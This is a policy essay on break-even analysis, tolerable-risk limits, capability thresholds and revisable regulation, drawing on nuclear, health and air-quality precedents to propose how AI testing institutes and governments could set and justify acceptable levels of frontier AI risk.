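### Impact assessment and break-even analysis

A regulatory impact assessment is a published estimate of what a proposed rule would cost and achieve. The government department that wants the rule describes the problem, lists the options, including doing nothing, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. It expresses these in money where it can and converts future sums to present values. Ministers choose an option, the public can comment on the draft, and Parliament can ask questions. In Britain an independent panel, the Regulatory Policy Committee, also checks the larger assessments.

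Officials can go through these steps without disclosing much. In the assessment for the NICE regulations, the department entered "N/A" for the low, high and best estimates of costs and benefits. It argued that the new power would cost nothing in itself, because only a later instruction to NICE would have effects. Yet the government had announced the first use of the power eight days earlier, and there was already an estimate, made by NICE, of how many more medicines NICE would recommend. A House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the special attention of the House because the explanatory material gave too little information, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), but they still took effect.

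When a department cannot estimate the benefits of a measure because nobody knows how likely the danger is, it can use break-even analysis. Analysts work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then ask whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended the method in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, for rules whose important effects are hard to quantify. American officials have used it for measures against terrorism, where past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

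Here is how it would work for an AI test, with invented figures. A 30-day test, the longest that a recent US order allows, delays the release of a model and costs society 200 million. It might avert a harm of 20 billion. The test breaks even when

reduction in probability × 20 billion = 200 million

so the reduction has to be 200 million ÷ 20 billion, or 1 per cent. The test pays if it cuts the probability of the harm by at least one percentage point, for instance from 3 per cent to 2.

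People can use this result without knowing the exact probability, but they have to judge whether a cut of one percentage point is realistic. Suppose experts think the untested model has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm. The test has a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault, and the developer fixes half of the faults it hears about. The test then reduces the probability by 10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 points, and is worth twice its cost. If the initial chance of harm were only half a per cent, even a perfect test could not reduce it by a full point, and the institute should look for a shorter or cheaper test.

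The table, also with invented figures, shows how the required reduction changes with the cost and the harm.

| Cost of the delay | Harm of 5 billion | Harm of 20 billion | Harm of 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 200 million | 4 points | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 400 million | 8 points | 2 points | 0.8 points |

People who disagree with the result can say which figure they reject. A developer might argue that a month's delay costs 400 million. Officials might reply that some of its lost sales would go to competitors, so they would be a loss to the developer but not to society. A biologist might doubt that 30 days are enough to find the fault. The same calculation can also show whether extending a ten-day test to 30 days reduces the probability enough to justify the added cost.

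The method works badly for the most extreme harms. If analysts enter a large enough loss, the method justifies almost any delay, however unlikely the danger. They also have to put deaths and money on one scale to total the harm. Governments therefore sometimes set a limit on acceptable harm instead of weighing each case. Even so, an institute could publish a break-even figure with its advice and leave the minister or developer to decide whether the delay is worthwhile.

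### Published reasons and dissents

Many of an institute's choices are too small for an impact assessment. The decision to spend all ten days of a test on cyberattacks, for example, would need a record of a page at most. A useful record would name the people who decided, list the options they considered, and explain why they chose as they did, what they gave up and what evidence would make them reconsider. Anyone who disagreed could add a dissent. The institute's remit would still set the aim, and the people affected could use the record to object.

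The FDA's 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, is a good example of a decision recorded with its dissents. A senior official overruled the agency's reviewers to approve the drug. A manager of the reviewers appealed within the agency, and the commissioner let the approval stand. The FDA published the memos from both sides, so doctors and patients could see that the dispute was about whether a small rise in a muscle protein was likely to help patients, and how much evidence the agency should demand for a disease with no good treatment.

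Publishing a record can also change what people say in meetings. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish old transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, which its members had not known existed. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the discussions before and after that decision. Newer members came better prepared afterwards, but they also challenged their colleagues less. The paper concluded that the benefit was probably larger than the loss. An institute can reduce the loss by publishing reasons and dissents soon after a decision and keeping the word-for-word discussion private for longer. The Bank of England does this, releasing its committee's transcripts after eight years.

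A written record does not by itself make a decision fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin addressed this problem in the late 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments. People who disagree about justice may never agree on which patients should come first, so Daniels and Sabin asked what process they could all accept. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness" and set out four conditions:

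- **Publicity:** people can find out what the body decided and why.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the body meets the other conditions.

NICE has drawn on this work to explain how it makes value judgements, and its appeals process gives people a real chance to object. The Bank of England satisfies the publicity condition well, but nobody can appeal against its interest rate decisions. Instead, the committee that sets the rate meets again within weeks and can change it, which may work better than an appeal when conditions change quickly and an appeal would take months.

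A body can satisfy all of the conditions and still make a bad decision, and people who disagree about what counts as a relevant reason may also disagree about who is fair-minded. The relevance condition would at least exclude some reasons. For example, an AI institute could not properly skip a test because the results might embarrass a company that the government wanted to attract.

### The case against being explicit

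*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, explains why societies often prefer to hide choices like these. A society that says life is priceless still has to decide how much to spend on saving lives. If it states the amount, it admits that it is letting some people die. The book distinguishes deciding how much of a scarce thing to provide from deciding who gets it. Societies often set the amount quietly, in a budget, and then decide who gets it as though the shortage were natural. They also switch methods of choosing as the drawbacks of each become visible.

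Kidney dialysis shows how this can happen. In the early 1960s a hospital in Seattle had too few machines, and a committee of mostly laypeople chose which patients would live, based partly on their jobs, their families and whether they went to church. When the press described the committee's work, many people were appalled. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, which cost far more than expected. This can be read as evidence that openness makes it impossible to ration anything, but openness also ended a method of choosing that few people could defend once they knew about it.

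Britain rationed dialysis more quietly. *The Painful Prescription* (Aaron and Schwartz, 1984) describes how British doctors kept older patients off dialysis by telling them or their families that it was medically unsuitable. This caused much less outrage, because the patients did not know that anybody had made a choice. The main reason to reject concealment is that it protects the institution from criticism and leaves the people who lose out with nothing to appeal against. Calabresi and Bobbitt were themselves uneasy about concealment, and ended their book by defending honesty, since people can only resist what they know is happening.

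Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured this outrage experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They asked some participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others judged an administrator who had one liver and had to choose between two boys. People thought better of the administrator choosing between two boys if he agonised over the decision. But when the choice was between a boy and money, they thought worse of him for taking a long time, even if he saved the boy, because they found it offensive even to consider the trade.

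An institute that announced that a month's testing was not worth 200 million could expect a similar reaction. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, found that people often accept such a trade when someone presents it as a painful choice between lives, or as routine. Testing one model longer often means not testing another, or delaying a tool that would help patients, and the institute should say so when it is true. A dishonest institute could use the same framing to justify any saving by claiming that it would save lives.

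NICE's experience suggests that a public body can survive the anger that explicit trade-offs provoke, though ministers may override it. NICE has published a monetary figure for a year of healthy life for more than twenty years. When it rejected expensive cancer drugs, newspapers and patients protested, and in 2011 the government set up a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for them. Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) found that the fund had cost £1.27 billion by 2016, and that only 18 of the 47 drug uses it covered had trial evidence of longer survival. NICE's explicit reasoning did not prevent the override, but it allowed researchers to work out afterwards what the override had cost and how little patients had gained.

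Another objection is that numbers look more certain than they are. Claxton and colleagues' figure of £12,936 looks accurate to the pound, but its uncertainty runs to thousands of pounds. The probabilities in an AI break-even calculation would be far less certain still, because nobody has a long record of comparable harms. Officials may also give more attention to the costs they can count, such as lost sales, than to the dangers they cannot. The remedy is to publish ranges and show which assumption would reverse the decision, as the table of break-even figures does. Where even a range would be a guess, an institute could do what the Bank did in April 2026. The committee was unsure how long the war in the Middle East would last, so it published three scenarios for inflation without giving probabilities.

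Some philosophers doubt that all values fit on a common scale. Joseph Raz proposed a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose someone cannot say whether a career in law or in music would be better for her. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Often it does not, which suggests that the careers were never equal and that neither is better. An institute may be in the same position when it weighs a company's confidentiality against the public's interest in knowing about a weakness. It could assign each a monetary value, but the result would depend entirely on the amounts it chose.

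This is a good objection to putting a money value on every loss, but not to keeping a record. The institute still has to publish the weakness or withhold it. It can describe each loss in its own terms, such as the number of people at risk or the secrets that would become public, and explain which it chose to accept. A later panel can read this description and disagree. Bailey defended leaving λ open in a similar way. He did not want to fix the weight in advance, but he accepted that the committee should explain afterwards how it had weighed inflation against output in the particular case.

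### What AI institutes do now

No AI institute appears to use any of the four methods in full. The British and American institutes have published test results and some of their methods, but they do not regularly publish the options they rejected, their reasons or any dissents. Nor do they have an independent panel that would hear a developer's appeal against a finding. Impact assessment has reached AI mainly through legislation. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, but it covered the cost of the law, not the choices testers make under it. The American institute came closest to consulting as NICE does when, in 2024, it published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of models and asked for comments.

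The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 resembled a governor's open letter, but no fixed event triggered it, and no published rule specified what it had to cover or required the Prime Minister to reply. A government could easily add such rules. Each year, the minister would send the institute a public remit naming the harms it should put first. If a developer released a frontier model that the institute had not been able to test, or a serious incident occurred in an area it had tested, the director would have to write to the minister within a set number of days, explaining what happened, what the institute had given up and what it would now do differently. The minister would have to answer. Under these rules, the loss of access in September 2026 would have led to an official explanation instead of a series of newspaper reports.

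That arrangement needs a minister who is willing to give public answers, but the institute could start keeping decision records without one. Some entries would have to stay secret because they describe a dangerous ability or a company's confidential work. The staff could publish the others at once and set a date for reviewing the secret ones. They could also record each dissent before anyone knows who was right.

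## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

For the worst harms, where break-even analysis works badly, a government can state in advance how much risk it will tolerate and then check whether an activity stays below that level. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants have worked this way for decades.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He thought the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. The word "tolerable" was new to this field. A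 tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of some benefit, expecting somebody to keep it under control. This idea is still central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the activity in a year. For members of the public it is 1 in 10,000, because people who live near a plant did not choose the risk and may gain little from it. Any risk above the limit is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

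HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) traces fixed limits to the belief that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. An operator that cannot get below the limit has to stop, whatever the benefits of its work. Below the limit, by contrast, the ALARP duty takes into account the cost of reducing risk further.

Suppose 200 people live near a factory, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an accident there in a given year. A new valve would cut this to 1 in 100,000, preventing 0.008 deaths a year, or 0.2 over 25 years. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the valve is worth £200,000. The company has to buy it unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to that benefit. It would probably have to pay £300,000, but not £20 million.

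HSE has no fixed ratio for what counts as grossly disproportionate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites critics who call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) complains that companies can also misuse the limits. An easy mistake is to compare each hazard with the limit separately. Someone who faces ten hazards, each just below the limit, faces almost ten times the tolerable risk.

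### American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its figures for tolerable risk on the risks of everyday life. In June 1986 it approved a policy that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. According to NRC documents, the chance that a reactor accident quickly kills an average person living nearby should be at most 0.1 per cent of that person's chance of dying in any other accident. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that cancer deaths from reactor operations should likewise not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

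If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal for reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million. That is 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public. But the commissioners told their staff to write into the policy that the figures are NRC "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one has not broken a rule. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulator uses the goals to judge whether a new requirement for nuclear plants is worth imposing.

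A goal would suit an AI institute that can only advise, but the American method of comparison is harder to copy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could require nuclear power to be about as safe for society as other ways of generating electricity, such as coal. Frontier AI has no obvious alternative that could serve as a similar benchmark.

### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk miss much of what worries people about AI. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people in a country of 70 million. An average resident's chance of dying in it is 1 in 70 million a year, which is far below HSE's broadly acceptable level, but few governments would ignore the risk.

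Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents with many victims, but they agree much less on what these limits should be. Koessler and colleagues found that for an accident killing 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. The Dutch nuclear regulator makes its limit a hundred times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. It allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

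### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold for AI would work like these limits, setting a level of probability and severity of harm above which people do not accept an activity. For example, a government might decide that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing €10 billion in damage by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or review, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

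*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers mostly use capability thresholds. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Capability thresholds are popular mainly because developers can test what a model is able to do. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent those people are and how well society can defend itself. Governments hold much of that information, while developers know more about their models and how people use them.

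Regulators elsewhere also use a measurable substitute for risk. HSE limits the concentration of harmful substances in workplace air, which an inspector can measure, and describes dose as a "necessary surrogate for risk". HSE could draw on medical and animal studies that linked doses to illness, but the link between a model's test score and actual harm is much less certain.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that developers seemed to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but mostly ignored how likely that harm was. A capability threshold set this way can be too strict if few attackers could use the capability, or too lax if many could. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the developer has not stated how much harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 3 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. The company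 wrote of bringing risk to an "acceptable" level but did not define that level.

Koessler and colleagues proposed using both kinds of threshold:

1. A regulator, or failing that the developer, states a risk threshold.
2. Experts build a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's abilities to a harm.
3. They use it to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without extra safeguards. This becomes the capability threshold.
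4. When a new model arrives, testers check mainly whether it has reached the capability threshold.

Risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. For instance, a developer could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax based on a risk estimate if it had good reasons to distrust that estimate. This discretion makes the proposal workable, but it also gives developers an excuse to ignore inconvenient results.

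The risk threshold is still useful because it puts different dangers on one scale, so a developer can notice that it accepts far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens. Setting it also makes the developer decide how much risk is acceptable before seeing the results for a model it wants to sell.

Later proposals aim to make the risk models more exact. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Murray and colleagues that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how well attackers would do without AI, and uses test scores to judge how much an AI model would help at each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Raman and colleagues proposed thresholds for harms such as discrimination and deception, but Yeung warned that such harms are hard to express in these terms. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying a developer's criteria to actual harm as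 an open problem.

### Who sets the criteria in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not specify how much risk is too much. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to the developers that sign it. Each developer defines measurable tiers of model ability for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

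The developer also has to justify its tiers, add a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements in the model, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. It must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, though an estimate such as "moderate" is enough.

Developers have to define their risk tiers in advance, but they can confirm the document containing the tiers as late as two weeks before they put a model on the market. They can also update the document later, provided they record how and why. This commitment is therefore weaker than it sounds, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praised it and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that it would at least prevent developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

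The EU's AI Office can question that record. It has enforced the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office can ask a developer to defend its tiers, but the code contains no figure to compare them with.

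### Dividing a limit between model releases

Suppose a society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a particular disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, and developers release 50 frontier models a year. These figures are invented. If every release gets an equal share, each may add a risk of

1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 1/500,000

or 2 in a million. The share has to cover the model's whole life, because old models stay in use while new ones arrive. A model in use for three years could add only about 0.7 in a million each year. If developers released 100 models a year, every share would halve.

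As long as any one model is enough to cause the disaster, the chance that at least one does so cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. Equal shares of 2 in a million therefore keep the total within the limit, whether or not the risks are correlated. If they are, the total may be much lower. For example, if all 50 models have the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them would cause the disaster or none would, the total risk equals the risk from one model, and each could have the full 1 in 10,000. If the 50 models are variants of five base models, and only variants of the same base model share flaws, each could have 20 in a million.

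Shares can also be unequal, for example if most releases are minor updates and only a few models bring new abilities. In the table, five major releases share 80 per cent of the total and 45 minor updates share the rest.

| How the risks are related or shared | Risk allowed per release |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, independent risks | 2 in a million |
| Equal shares, one flaw common to all 50 models | 100 in a million |
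| Equal shares, five base models with separate flaws | 20 in a million |
| Unequal shares: each of 5 major releases | 16 in a million |
| Unequal shares: each of 45 minor updates | 0.4 in a million |

An institute should be slow to treat shared flaws among models as a reason to allow more risk, because the same flaw in 50 models could cause a larger disaster. Testers can share mistakes too. If their method underestimates every model's risk tenfold, dividing the tolerable risk equally among the models produces a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 when the models fail independently. Testing models one at a time also misses any disaster that requires two of them together.

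Unequal shares make sense if some models bring much larger benefits, but every developer would then argue that its own model deserved more. The US aviation regulator faced a simpler version of this problem with rocket launches. It used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which was simpler and kept the total about the same.

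A yearly limit also guards against a common error among developers, counting only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose ten companies sell models that would help the same attacker equally well. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, because the attacker would use another, so by this measure none of the ten adds any risk, even though together they create all of it. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning about this "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises while each model looks harmless compared with those already available.

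Whether 2 in a million is strict depends on the disaster. For an accident that killed 10,000 people, the Dutch nuclear formula would allow each plant a yearly chance of 1 in 100 billion. That is 200,000 times stricter than the 2 in a million allotted to each AI release in this example.

### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

No practical number of failure-free trials could show that a model's risk is as low as 2 in a million. Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk is hard to estimate. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a rate, scientists have a poor understanding of why models fail, and experts may not think of every way a disaster could happen. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose low estimates.

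Somebody has to set the capability thresholds with or without a stated risk limit, but they have to justify their choice if there is one. Suppose five groups a year try to make a pathogen with a model's help, and the limit on added risk is 2 in a million per release. A model that only repeats textbook knowledge raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 10 million. This adds 0.5 in a million in total, which is within the limit. A model that can correct mistakes in the laboratory raises each group's chance by 1 in 100,000. This adds 50 in a million, or 25 times the limit. The capability threshold should therefore lie between these two abilities, and a developer that wants to release the stronger model needs safeguards that stop at least 96 per cent of the attempts.

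If the estimate of 50 in a million could be ten times too high or too low, the share of attempts that the safeguards must stop could be anywhere from 60 to 99.6 per cent. That range is wide, but it still rules out releasing the stronger model with safeguards that stop only half. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the model might need no safeguards at all or almost perfect ones, and the limit would rule out very little. A limit narrows the choice only when the uncertainty is smaller than the gap between the estimated risk and the limit.

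The reply is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where investigators have records of attackers and their methods, than for loss of control, which has no relevant history. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each judge one stage of a biological attack, such as obtaining the material or releasing it, without estimating the overall risk.

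When an AI institute cannot estimate a risk even roughly, it could draw on HSE's practice. As uncertainty grows, HSE demands stricter precautions and may give more weight to how bad the harm would be than to how likely it is. For everyday hazards, it relies mostly on established good practice instead of making a new calculation each time. The institute could likewise publish the safeguards it expects at each level of AI ability and ask a developer that omits one to explain why. Working out what else a developer could do and at what cost, as ALARP requires, is often easier than estimating the remaining risk.

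An institute also has to decide which harms count, because nobody could finish a list of every possible harm. HSE does not expect companies to address hazards they could not reasonably foresee. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold might cover harm to users and harm by criminals, but leave out indirect effects such as lost jobs.

### Who should set the limit

If nobody else sets a limit, developers do so implicitly each time they release a model. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they decided. Developers know their models best, but they profit from a release while other people bear much of the potential harm. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives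 to set the limit.

An institute has the expertise to estimate risks, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide how much risk society accepts. If an institute both set the limit and tested against it, it might also choose a limit that its tests could easily confirm. HSE is a partial counterexample, because it is an expert body and it wrote the British limits. But it acted on the recommendation of a public inquiry and published its reasoning for debate. In the United States, the NRC made its own proposal after its advisory committee, industry groups and a reactor company had made theirs.

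Ministers answer to voters, can act quickly and can see intelligence about attackers. They also want investment and good relations with other governments, which may tempt them to relax a limit, as when they raised NICE's threshold alongside a trade deal. They can avoid debate by classifying the figure, as the United States does. A vote in Parliament would be public and have more authority. Parliament is slow, but this matters less for a limit on harm than for a list of dangerous abilities, because the limit doesn't have to change with every new model. The bigger problem may be persuading politicians to vote for any number above zero.

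A citizens' panel could make that easier. Ziosi and colleagues report that in 2025 Choi and Rogers proposed public input into thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues proposed panels representing several interests. Panel members can spend days hearing evidence and do not face re-election. However, nobody elected them, and the organisers can influence the result by choosing which experts the panel hears.

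A calculation of expected deaths can leave out what the public values. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies offering adventure activities, although deaths had been rare. Consultation had shown that people expected an especially high standard of care from those companies.

In 2001, HSE described how Britain divided the job of limiting exposure to chemicals at work between several bodies. One committee examined the scientific evidence and looked for a level of exposure with minimal risk. If it could not find one, as with many substances that cause cancer, a second committee weighed the danger to health against the cost of reducing exposure. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, then consulted the public before approving a limit.

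For AI, the institute could publish its risk estimates and their uncertainty, and a citizens' panel could recommend how much risk to accept. Ministers would propose a limit and Parliament would vote on it. Developers would then set capability thresholds consistent with that limit, and the institute would check the thresholds. Parliament could not divide a worldwide limit among American and Chinese developers without an agreement between governments. Until one exists, the institute could still use the limit domestically by warning ministers whenever it estimated that a model's risk exceeded its share of the limit.

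## Rules designed to be revised

A limit on tolerable risk can stand for decades, but the rules that apply it go out of date because they name particular tests, thresholds and kinds of model. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, people depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct and finding out quickly whether they were wrong.

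Policy researchers use the term "planned adaptation" for the legal version of this, in which a rule sets out in advance when officials will review it, on what evidence, and who can change it. Rules without such a plan can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report on the subject, gives the example of cast metal parts. When manufacturers were still learning to cast metal reliably, regulators made them add metal as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still in place.

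### Five ways to make a rule revisable

Legislators have several devices to choose from. They differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | What sets it off | Evidence | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date | A fresh assessment of what people have learned since the last review | The agency or the legislature | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | A date | Whatever the legislature chooses to consider | The legislature | The rule lapses |
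| Automatic trigger | A measurement | The measurement itself | Nobody, once the formula is law | The rule changes |
| Definition that an agency can update | The agency's view that the definition is out of date | Technical data | The agency, within limits set by the legislature | The old definition stays |
| If-then commitment | An event named in advance | A test or report showing that the event has happened | Whoever judges the test | The new duty never starts |

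A scheduled review is the mildest of these, because an agency that misses the date can keep enforcing the old rule. A sunset clause puts much more pressure on legislators, since the rule lapses on a set date unless they renew it. But it can remove a rule that people still need. The US programme that set security standards for chemical plants at risk of terrorist attack lapsed this way in July 2023, though nobody had shown that the danger had passed. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

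An automatic trigger avoids the need for a vote. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government if the deal exceeds a certain value, and the law adjusts that value every year to the size of the economy. This works because economists have an established method for measuring the economy, and a company planning a merger cannot influence the figure. A trigger based on an AI test score would be less secure, since a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold.

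Letting an agency update a definition is slower than using a formula but leaves room for judgement. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrate why this matters with SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, the figure would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million figure would have taken a new bill. Earlier drafts had left the definition to a regulator, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost threshold as a political concession, to reassure start-ups that the bill would not affect them.

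An if-then commitment adds a duty if a named event occurs and leaves the rules unchanged until then. For example, a law could require stronger protection against theft once a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The capability thresholds that developers set for themselves are voluntary commitments of this kind. This approach is attractive when people disagree about what AI will soon be able to do, because someone who thinks the event will never happen can accept the duty without expecting to have to fulfil it. However, the commitment only works if someone with access to the model tests for the event.

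### How rarely governments plan to adapt

Every US president since the 1970s has called for the government to check whether its old rules still make sense. But *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) searched for American programmes that did so and found few.

Researchers collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, from a lawyers' survey of agencies and from suggestions by officials and others. To count as planned adaptation, an initiative needed both a prior commitment to re-examine an existing rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. More than half failed an easier test, because the researchers could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it dealt only with minor matters. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no sign that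 any agency had kept one.

Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without learning anything new about their effects, while others learned about the effects but left the rules as they were. The road safety agency kept publishing studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result. An AI institute could easily end up in the same position, with excellent tests but no process for using the results to change its rules.

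Five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The search was informal and limited to the United States, so the true number could be higher, though probably not large. In the highest-stakes cases, pressure for revision came from outside the agencies. Congress, for instance, imposed the air pollution reviews on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Officials told the researchers that they had barely enough money to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. An agency that changes its mind also risks looking weak, and it is awkward to punish a company for breaking a rule the agency may soon drop.

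McCray and colleagues also point out that a planned review encourages research into whether a decision was right. If everyone regards the decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for that research. A review date gives researchers and their funders a deadline and an audience for the results. But the review needs secure funding too. Scientists used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, until the core grant ended in 1995 and each update had to wait for a new group of sponsors.

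A later study, Bennear and Wiener's *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), sorted legal duties to review regulations into three types. Some laws require a review at a fixed interval, some leave the timing vague, and some let an outsider, such as a state governor, request one. According to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), at least 20 laws set an interval and at least 20 more use words such as "periodically". Interviews with agency staff suggested that a fixed interval makes a review more likely to happen.

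Vague wording lets agencies avoid reviewing their rules. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that has a "significant" effect on a "substantial" number of small businesses. Congress did not define either word, and government auditors found that agencies interpreted both in ways that let them skip the review.

### Five-yearly reviews of air quality

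The EPA's air quality standards are the most developed example of planned adaptation. Since 1977 the law has required the agency to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and an independent committee checks whether they have missed or misread anything. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency decides.

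For fine particles, or soot, this has worked well. Congress funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews, and the National Academies, an independent scientific body, helped direct it. The agency began by limiting all airborne particles. When studies linked illness more closely to the smaller ones, it narrowed the limit to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added another for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that soot control accounted for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation.

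The timetable has been much less successful. Five of the six reviews were overdue in April 2026, according to the dates in *NAAQS* (2026), a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block.

| Pollutant | Current limit dates from | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2024 | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
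| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |

Delay is normal across air pollution law. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, examined more than 1,000 deadlines. It found that the agency had missed 84 per cent of those with a fixed date, by an average of 4.3 years. McCray and colleagues were more forgiving, and suggested that five years may be too short for careful science.

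When the agency fell behind on its reviews, environmental groups used to keep them moving by asking a court to order it to proceed. Jenner & Block report that the groups have stopped doing this under the present administration because they expect to dislike the outcome. People have reason to enforce a duty to review only if they trust the reviewer to follow the evidence.

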